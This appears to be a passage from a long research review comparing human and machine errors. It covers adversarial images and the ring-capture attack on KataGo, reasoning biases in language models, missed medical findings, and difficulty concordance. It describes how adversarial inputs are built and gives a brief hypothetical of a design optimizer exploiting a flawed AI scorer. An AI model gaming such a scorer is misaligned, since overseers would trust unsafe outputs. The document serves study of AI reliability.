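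The decline in errors is large enough that the small sample hardly matters, but it doesn't show whether people make the same errors as models, because nobody sorted the human descriptions into the five types. The remaining errors can also be easy to miss. People described one photograph as a man thrown backwards from his surfboard by a wave, while a 2024 model described a surfer "maneuvering his board on a breaking wave". Anyone who read that caption without the picture would have no reason to doubt it. Murlidaran and Eckstein also point to other tests in which such models struggled with orientation, counting and spatial relations.

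It is uncertain how far these differences between human and machine errors carry over to professional work. Most of the kappas come from experiments in which people saw one object for a fraction of a second and chose from 16 everyday categories. The viewing time has to be short because people make fewer errors when they have longer to look, and a larger share of those errors come from lapses of attention or pressing the wrong button. A radiologist can study a scan for minutes, compare it with last year's and ask a colleague, and the remaining errors may be quite different from those people make in a glimpse.

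## Do adversarial inputs show that machines perceive differently?

People as well as machines failed on the worst distortions in those tests. An adversarial input is one that someone alters or chooses on purpose to make a system fail, often with a change that people ignore or do not notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that an image-recognition network labelled correctly and had a program search for a tiny change that would produce a wrong label. The search succeeded on every picture they tried. AlexNet labelled a series of pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged less than 1% of a pixel's brightness range.

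Random changes as small as adversarial ones have very little effect. In a test with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, but about half were still labeled correctly. None of the adversarial digits were, although the changes to them were only about a sixteenth as large. Some adversarial digits also fooled other networks. One network misread 20% of the digits altered to fool a larger network, but none when the researchers added somewhat stronger random noise instead.

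### Why tiny changes add up

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed it so slightly that people see no difference, but a network labelled the altered image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. They argued that simple arithmetic is enough to explain the error.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score for "gibbon". Each number then shifts by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If every shift has the same sign as its weight, they all push the score up together. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the remainder grows only with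 the square root of how many there are:

aligned shifts: 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6.0

random shifts, typically: √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

If the score is the logit of the probability that the picture shows a gibbon, a move from −3 to 3 raises that probability from about 5% to 95%. A move of 0.016 changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. The effect of aligned shifts depends heavily on the size of the picture. With the same weights, they would move the score by only 0.03 in a small picture of a digit, which has 784 values.

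A real network is not a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought that common networks behave enough like one for the argument to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks respond less linearly to adversarial changes than to random ones, which is the opposite of what the argument requires. The arithmetic probably explains why many invisible changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't explain why networks are sensitive to those particular patterns.

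### Defects, or patterns that people do not use?

On one reading, adversarial inputs expose a defect. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village because they work well on ordinary pictures but fail on others. If that is right, engineers should be able to repair the defect without losing anything of value. Training on altered pictures cut one network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but when the retrained network was wrong, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

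Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different reading, in which the networks have found real statistical patterns that people do not use. They define a feature as a number f(x) that a classifier can compute from a picture x. With two possible labels, y = 1 or y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

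average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make the feature point to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a cat's ears over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

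To test this, the researchers altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network gave it a different label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

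| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same new label for the whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the bottom row must have relied on the faint patterns. If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will wrongly call dogs cats in the test. This network was right far more often than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so the faint patterns must predict the correct label in ordinary photographs. The result also suggests why one adversarial picture can fool several networks, since networks that learn from similar photographs tend to pick up similar patterns.

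The experiment is good evidence that such patterns exist, but they do not account for every adversarial input. Ilyas and colleagues concede that another researcher built adversarial pictures from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the faint patterns are as useful as the ones people see. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

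Some of the patterns may also be less foreign than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers averaged the changes that fooled many different networks, and a frog shape appeared in what had looked like noise.

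Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that even a pattern that predicts well might not be knowledge. He adds a third category, the artefact, to signal and noise. A viewer can use a lens flare to locate the light source, but the flare's shape depends partly on the lens. Buckner used to get a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a particular German forest in bright sun, so the migraine predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

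On the other hand, many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in feathers that look plain to people. Those contrasts are real even though people cannot see them, and some of the networks' patterns may be real in the same way. Buckner suggests two checks. Researchers can see whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether intervening on the pattern changes anything else. (Treating his migraine would not have changed the forest.)

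The difference between knowledge and artefact matters less than it sounds to the people who supervise a system, because they cannot see the pattern in either case. If a network labels a scan correctly because of a pattern no radiologist can perceive, a radiologist also cannot tell when that pattern is missing. Artefacts seem more dangerous, since a new camera or file format could remove them from every picture at once.

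### Are people immune?

People are also somewhat susceptible to these changes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, with each network's input blurred to imitate the human retina. They showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes, of up to 32 out of 255 brightness levels, were noticeable, but someone with time to look would generally still name the right animal.

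Any added noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same noise upside down. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate when the noise was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. On other trials, neither answer was right. For example, people had to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane with changes that pushed networks towards "dog". On these trials, people chose the answer the changes favoured more than half the time.

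Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. In one experiment, 389 people looked at two nearly identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked. For example, they were shown two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and were asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only two brightness levels, people chose the version altered towards the label named in the question on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose that version on 85.3%.

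This seems to be partly the same phenomenon as a network's confident error. The changes pushed people and networks in the same direction, which noise would not do, so both must be sensitive to some of the same faint patterns. But they give those patterns very different weight. Someone who has to say which omelette is more catlike can lean slightly towards one without thinking that either is a cat. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. Such a small bias would rarely cause an accident if the person has time to look, though a driver who glances at a road sign is in a situation closer to that of the people who saw each picture for 63 milliseconds.

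(There is some unfairness in the comparison. Nobody can tune a picture against a human brain in the way they can tune it against a network, so these experiments do not reveal how far the best possible attack on people would go.)

Another group of experiments tested whether people can guess the machine's wrong answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people meaningless-looking patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When people had to choose between the machine's label and a random one, they correctly identified the machine's label 74% of the time. Across eight experiments, most participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking like a bagel and being one, whereas the network has to pick the nearest label on its list.

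Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement than there had seemed to be. The original analysis counted a participant who matched the machine on two of 48 pictures as better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues also ran a new test in which all four labels suited the picture's colours and shapes, and agreement nearly disappeared.

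| Test | People chose the machine's label | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone, two labels | 74% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Zhou and Firestone, altered digits | 16% | 11% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, four plausible labels | 28.5% | 25% |

The reanalysis is more persuasive about whether people can predict the network's answers. People can often rule out absurd labels, but they mostly could not tell which of a thousand labels the network had chosen with more than 99% confidence. They also knew in these experiments that the machine had given a surprising answer, which someone supervising a system at work would not be told.

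### A blind spot in plain view

The limits of human eyesight could explain part of the gap between people and machines. Zhou and Firestone point out that some adversarial changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. That explanation does not apply to the board game Go, where players can see every stone.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

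More computing time helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it could examine ten million possibilities per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

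This failure fits the definition of an alien failure mode better than the altered pictures do, because we wouldn't expect a player far stronger than the world champion to overlook a danger that amateurs can learn to see.

The danger is also easy to explain to a beginner, so it ought to be easy to train away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

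- KataGo's developer had added positions with such rings to its training. The original attack stopped working, but a retrained attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even with extensive search. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of its games against a version from December 2023.
- The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The final defender could beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of its games against it, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender's training had taken.
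- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the design was to blame. Ring attacks beat this version as well.

The successful ring attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A person would find these variations about equally easy to handle. The programs apparently learned to deal with the rings they had encountered without learning the general danger. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. The newest program they attacked dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later versions.

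### From attacks to accidents

An attacker chooses the input, so the 97% success rate against KataGo is very weak evidence of how often it blunders in normal games. People, including professionals analysing their games, had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Adversarial pictures are also unlikely to turn up by accident. Szegedy and colleagues describe them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling will rarely find, and according to Zhou and Firestone, slightly rotating or resizing a picture like the altered panda is usually enough to restore the right label.

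The two kinds of failure are still related. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and others that any classifier whose inputs have many dimensions, human or machine, must have adversarial inputs if it makes some errors under ordinary noise. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of the 150,528 values makes the simple classifier above fail on 1% of noisy copies of a picture. A typical noisy copy is then about 388σ from the original, but the nearest failure is only 2.3σ away. A change in exactly the right direction can therefore cause an error even when it is about 170 times smaller than the noise.

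This means a classifier can get 99% of very noisy pictures right and still have an adversarial input extremely close to each of them, so the existence of such inputs is weak evidence that accidents are frequent. It also means engineers probably cannot eliminate adversarial inputs without eliminating nearly all ordinary errors too.

The search for a weakness doesn't have to be malicious, either. The Go attacker's training rewarded it for winning, and nobody told it to look for rings. Suppose an engineering firm has one program adjust a bridge design thousands of times to raise the safety score that another AI system gives it. If the scoring system overrates some unsafe designs, the first program may well find one. The success rates of deliberate attacks are then a better guide to the risk than the scoring system's record on designs that people drew.

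## Do language models reason wrongly in the ways people do?

The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had no human errors to copy. Language models learn from what people write, so they should pick up people's reasoning errors if the inheritance argument is right. They have picked up at least one such error in logic.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, the argument "all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid. Its first premise is false, but if both premises were true and at least one canine existed, the conclusion would have to be true.

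People often reject valid arguments because they know the conclusion is false. They also tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore, some dogs are canines." Psychologists call this a content effect. In 2024, Lampinen, Dasgupta and other researchers reported content effects in language models too.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the cause inside ten fairly small models. They built 1,280 arguments with two premises each and asked the models which were valid. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered immediately and when it first reasoned step by step.

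| Argument | Answered at once | Reasoned step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |

When the model answered at once, its accuracy on valid arguments was 39 percentage points lower if the conclusion was unbelievable, and its accuracy on invalid arguments was about 31 points lower if the conclusion was believable. The average of these two differences, 0.348, is the content effect. A model that judged validity purely by believability would score 1. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect from 0.348 to 0.096, and in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.213 to 0.014.

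A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged these numbers over the arguments a model called valid, then subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way, using single statements. The similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models they examined most closely, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The "valid" direction had almost no similarity to the directions for two other concepts.

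The overlap also affected the models' answers. Adding the "true" direction while a model was judging whether an argument was valid could flip its verdict. Models with more overlap also tended to have larger content effects. So when asked whether a conclusion followed, these models were partly judging whether it was true.

Language models do seem to learn some real logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and others that models learn a way of reasoning that does not depend on content, but that this reasoning is entangled with their knowledge of the world. The problem was still the subject of a research competition in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the entries, says the organisers divided each entrant's accuracy by a penalty that grew with its content effect.

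### From logic to everyday judgment

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight human biases other than content effects, using 27,500 prompts expanded from 220 scenarios. One example offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and a surgeon with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 89% of their patients survive, but the second sounds better.

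Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a very small version of Qwen2.5. Larger models were generally less biased, although the gains levelled off above about 32 billion parameters (the tuned numbers that make up a model). More detailed prompts reduced most biases but worsened one, the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances.

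These percentages are weak evidence that models and people err alike. Knipper and colleagues did not report giving the scenarios to people, and some of the answers they count as biased are defensible. Another of their examples describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress pants and a shirt. Picking the person in dress pants as the therapist counts as representativeness bias, the bias on which models did worst overall. But that is the better guess, because clothes are evidence about someone's job.

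Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a blank to fill from two options. If the soup is on the stove when Ali turns on the stove, people and models correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, both still tend to say that it gets warmer. The food matters too. With coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but with stew fewer than 1% did.

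People were right 71% of the time. Across question types, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of Gemma-4-12B, a small open model. Inattention does not explain the human errors well, because people who got a question wrong tended to repeat the error when they saw it again.

Some of the "errors" may be sensible readings of an odd question, though. In ordinary conversation, nobody would mention that Ali turned on the stove unless it had something to do with the stew. People and models may share a habit of interpretation here more than a flaw in reasoning. (For someone who relies on a model's answer, the distinction matters only if the model's reading differs from their own.)

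The strongest models resembled people less, which Studdiford and Lupyan attribute to these models avoiding errors that people often made. GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 90%.

### Leaving out what nobody asked about

People also miss things because they are looking for something else. In one experiment, researchers pasted a gorilla into a chest scan, and 83% of the radiologists searching it for lung nodules did not report the gorilla. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on AI.

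Shin gave four models 64 written scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and, separately, a life-threatening finding such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models usually did the nodule work-up properly, so a test of how well they assess nodules would not have revealed these omissions.

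Newer and larger models did not all do better. With a narrow task, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding at most 9% of the time. GPT-5 never reported it, but when the task was the ordinary nodule work-up, it gave usable answers to both versions of the question in only nine scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in at least 83% of scenarios, and in 96% even when the instructions explicitly forbade it to mention anything else. Shin suspects that the companies differ in how much weight they give in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers.

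The models' error is less like the radiologists' than it appears. The radiologists overlooked something in an image, whereas the scenarios stated the dangerous finding in words. A doctor who had just read "tension pneumothorax" would be very unlikely to write only about the nodule, although Shin did not test any doctors. Shin also argues that the mechanism is probably different, because human attention has a limited capacity, while the models could report the finding once the question allowed for it.

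A test with images is closer to the original experiment. Shin pasted a yellow star onto chest images and asked models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always mentioned it when asked to describe everything in the image.

Omissions in the written scenarios are fairly easy to remedy. Shin had a second model reread each case and flag anything critical that the first had left out. It caught every omission in 24 scenarios, and raised a false alert in 12% of cases that had no second finding. The second model works much like a hospital's second reader, but it has a broader question to answer.

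### Turning correct programs into wrong ones

Most of the studies so far start with a known human error and check whether models make it too. That approach can't find errors that people don't make. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead started with thousands of wrong answers from people and models, and tried to work out what rule would produce each one.

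The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. The puzzles are not multiple choice, so solvers can be wrong in an enormous number of ways.

More than 1,700 people had already tried the puzzles. LeGris and colleagues added two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran the second at three levels of reasoning effort. They set aside near-misses that could be misclicks, along with answers that merely copied a grid from the puzzle. For each remaining wrong answer, they did the following:

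1. They took a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. People had written such programs for 400 puzzles, and a language model wrote them for most of the other 400.
2. They showed a language model the program and the wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. It made 15 attempts, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines.
3. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it really produced the wrong answer, give or take two cells on all but the smallest grids.

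In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches the output of a program that makes the rightmost shape red instead. This simpler rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so people who gave that answer may have settled on a rule too early.

The method reproduced 49.1% of the human errors overall. The table covers the 400 puzzles that both people and models attempted. Its last column shows how well simple classifiers could tell a solver's errors from people's. That score is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen model error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human error on the same puzzle, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

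| Solver | Right answers | Wrong answers reproduced | Told apart from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 0.68–0.77 |

People and models went wrong in similar ways:

- They used rules that were too simple. The programs behind people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. Some of this comes from the method, which also shortened programs by 5% when LeGris and colleagues aimed it at correct answers, but that leaves about 14 percentage points. On puzzles that every solver sometimes failed, the extra shortening for models ranged from 12% for Qwen to 29% for GPT-OSS at low effort.
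- They accepted rules that explained only some of the examples. This was true of 21% of the human errors that the method reproduced, and of 20% to 40% of the models' errors.
- They relied on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it is. This was the most frequent type of error for everyone, at 45% for people and 43% to 64% for models.

LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best.

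The classifiers did not reliably beat chance on the two set-ups that were more accurate than people. The small differences they could use were spread across many features. For example, models were more likely to add a needless arithmetic step, and people were more likely to skip a drawing or colouring step.

I would not conclude from this that the better models make human errors in general. The classifiers saw only rough counts of each program's operations, on the 56 puzzles that people and every set-up sometimes failed, and the better models made relatively few errors to learn from. There is also a selection effect. The method can only reproduce an error that lies within a few changed lines of the correct solution, and a truly bizarre answer is unlikely to be that close. Any alien errors are therefore probably in the half that it could not reproduce. (People had a similar share of unexplained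 errors, so being unexplained does not make an error alien.)

People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. Their solve rates across puzzles had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model set-ups. The models often made errors on puzzles that people get right, but many of their errors resembled human ones. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so this comparison applies to somewhat less capable ones.

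### Errors that come from predicting text

Some errors are easier to explain by how language models work than by human psychology. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding procedure is the same for both.

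Some of the wrong answers were fluent. The correct decoding of one message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues trace this to training. A model that has learned to predict the next word favours likely text even when the task has nothing to do with likelihood. Roughly, the model weighs two things:

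weight of an answer = how well it fits the coded message × how likely it is as ordinary text

Suppose the model decodes unreliably, so that the right word fits only ten times better than a wrong one. If the wrong word is 100 times more common in that position, the model favors it by ten to one. A perfect decoder would give the wrong word a fit of zero, so its frequency would not matter. The effect should therefore fade as a model gets better at a task and return when the task gets harder.

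McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, beat earlier models on many of the same tests. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well at sorting words into alphabetical order and into reverse alphabetical order, which is a rarer task. But when every word on the list began with the same letter, which makes sorting harder, it did substantially better at alphabetical order.

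Results on other tasks also suggest that models do best where they have the most text to learn from. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six older models for the plurals of invented words. The models did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, and the size of a language's community predicted accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did.

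People do this to some extent too, since a tired proofreader often sees the word that ought to be there. But someone decoding a cipher letter by letter would not end up with an answer about the apocalypse. The error is also hard to catch because it pushes the answer towards text that sounds right, whereas a reader could see that a garbled message was wrong.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the cipher test on the models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains. Better decoding should have weakened it. A model can also avoid it by writing and running a short program, since the program's output doesn't depend on how likely the English text is.

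#### Hidden letters and one-way facts

Before a language model receives text, a separate program called a tokenizer usually cuts it into tokens (common words and parts of words) and replaces each with a number. "Strawberry" might reach the model as two or three numbers, which don't show how many times the letter r appears. The model has to learn the spelling of each token indirectly, from text that spells words out or breaks them up in different ways.

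This is why models that could write a decent essay were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". It is a good example of an alien failure mode, because a person who can write the word can also see its letters. Reasoning models can get around the problem by spelling the word out first, which gives each letter its own token. The underlying limitation remains in any model that uses such a tokenizer, so errors may still turn up when the model answers quickly or the string is unusual. (Not every counting error has this cause. GPT-4 counted 30 letters in a string of 29, and McCoy and colleagues point out that the number 30 is much more common in text.)

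Models can also learn a fact in one direction only. In 2023, Berglund and other researchers found that GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's parent but often could not name the celebrity when given the parent, a failure they called the reversal curse. Training on "Tom's mother is Mary" makes "Mary" more likely after "Tom's mother is", but does little to make "Tom" more likely after "Mary's son is" unless the training text also states the fact in that order.

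People have similar trouble with sequences, such as reciting the alphabet backwards, but a person who learns that Mary is Tom's mother can normally say who Mary's son is. Language models can fail at this when they have to recall the fact from training. If the fact is in the prompt, they can usually answer in either direction, so looking it up helps. Widely discussed facts tend to appear in both directions in the training text, so I still expect the problem in current models mainly with obscure facts.

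#### Forgetting in the wrong way

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tests. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while all the models perfectly repeated sequences of up to 20.

The researchers wanted models that forget as people do, for example to stand in for students when testing a teaching program. They told the models to imitate a person with a limited memory, or made them answer from a store of just four short notes. Both methods produced mistakes, but not human ones:

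| | People | Models told to imitate limited memory | Models with four notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one wrong digit, the next is also wrong | 71% | 56% | 94% |

Models imitating a person typically repeated the whole sequence with one or two digits changed in the middle. Their wrong answers had the right length 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Models with four notes often cut the sequence short.

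These slips appeared only because the researchers provoked them, so they are weak evidence of how often a model forgets in normal use. The four-note condition does partly resemble real use, though. Software that runs a model on a long job may replace earlier material with a summary to save space, and the model would then depend on what the summary kept.

### Do models copy human errors or share their causes?

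The errors that people and models share have two main explanations. Models may copy the errors from human text, or people and models may take the same shortcuts because they face similar problems with limited resources. If copying is the cause, models should mainly share the errors that people describe or make in writing. If limited resources are the cause, the errors should become rarer when a model puts more effort into a problem, and they should also appear on material that nobody has written about.

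Models can copy human preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people prefer more money to less. When the models made their own choices, both still favoured the currency that people had supposedly preferred.

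In another experiment, the models read scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models made more loss-averse choices when the paper reported a stronger effect, even though it described loss aversion as a bias. But the models had instructions to answer using only the information in the paper, so this is weaker evidence of faulty reasoning. The experiment also shows what models copy from a prompt, which may differ from what they absorb in training.

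*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tested the effect of training more directly. It gave each of two small models the later training designed for the other, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same later training, which suggests that pre-training is the main source.

This is consistent with models copying human errors but does not establish it, because a model can learn a bias from text that contains no errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in writing also have true premises. If so, truth is a fairly good sign of validity, and a model could learn to rely on it. People might learn the same habit from the same kind of evidence.

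The experiments that vary effort are better evidence for a common cause. GPT-OSS has the same training at every effort level but used simpler wrong rules when it reasoned less. Qwen2.5-32B lost most of its content effect when it reasoned step by step. Copying alone does not predict either result. The ARC errors are also hard to explain as copies, since few people write down their wrong answers to puzzles about coloured grids. The memory tests are further evidence against copying, because the models had presumably read a lot about human forgetting and still could not imitate it well.

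Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the common mechanism in attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the abstract relation in a scenario, such as north or south, and others to its particular content, such as a painting or a mountain. When they switched off the content heads, a model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

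The researchers conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns in everyday reasoning. The evidence is good for models, at least the open ones they could inspect. It is indirect for people, because nobody can switch off parts of a human brain as they can with a model, and different mechanisms can produce similar answers.

I think copying explains some of the shared biases, and limited effort explains more of the shared reasoning errors. If that is right, those errors should become rarer as models reason for longer, and a growing share of models' failures will be on problems that people find easy. But more reasoning will not remove every dangerous error, since GPT-5 reasons before it answers and still left out the collapsed lung.

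## Does what people find hard predict where AI fails?

If models fail more and more on problems that people find easy, users can no longer assume that a model that solves hard problems will solve easy ones of the same kind, which is the rule they rely on most. People who can handle hard cases seldom fail on easy ones, so nobody tests whether a calculus teacher can add, and a manager gives a new employee the simple cases and checks the complicated ones. A user who has watched a model solve an integral will naturally trust it to add up a bill.

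Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a system errs more on items that people find harder and is reliable on items they find easy. A system can meet the first requirement without the second. For example, if a model fails 10% of easy items, 30% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones, its errors rise with human difficulty, as a user would expect. But a user who stops checking the easy items will miss errors in one in ten of them.

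### No safe zone in the GPT-4 generation

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of easy items on which models make no errors. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and BLOOM, an open research project. The models did five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given one, answering science questions, and rearranging information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers phrased each kind of task in 15 ways that a real user might choose.

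To rate difficulty, the researchers asked people how likely the average person would be to fail. For most tasks, they found a simple property that matched those expectations, such as the number of carries in an addition, and converted it to a score from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" (fee) scored 18, and "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) scored 97. The scores reflect what mostly non-expert people expected, which suits the purpose because users act on their expectations.

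The models' errors rose with difficulty in almost every case, but the models were unreliable even on easy items. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect from low to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail on "Add 3913 and 92", and may succeed if the user writes "3913 + 92 =" instead. The newer models also declined fewer questions, so their failures on easy items usually looked like ordinary answers.

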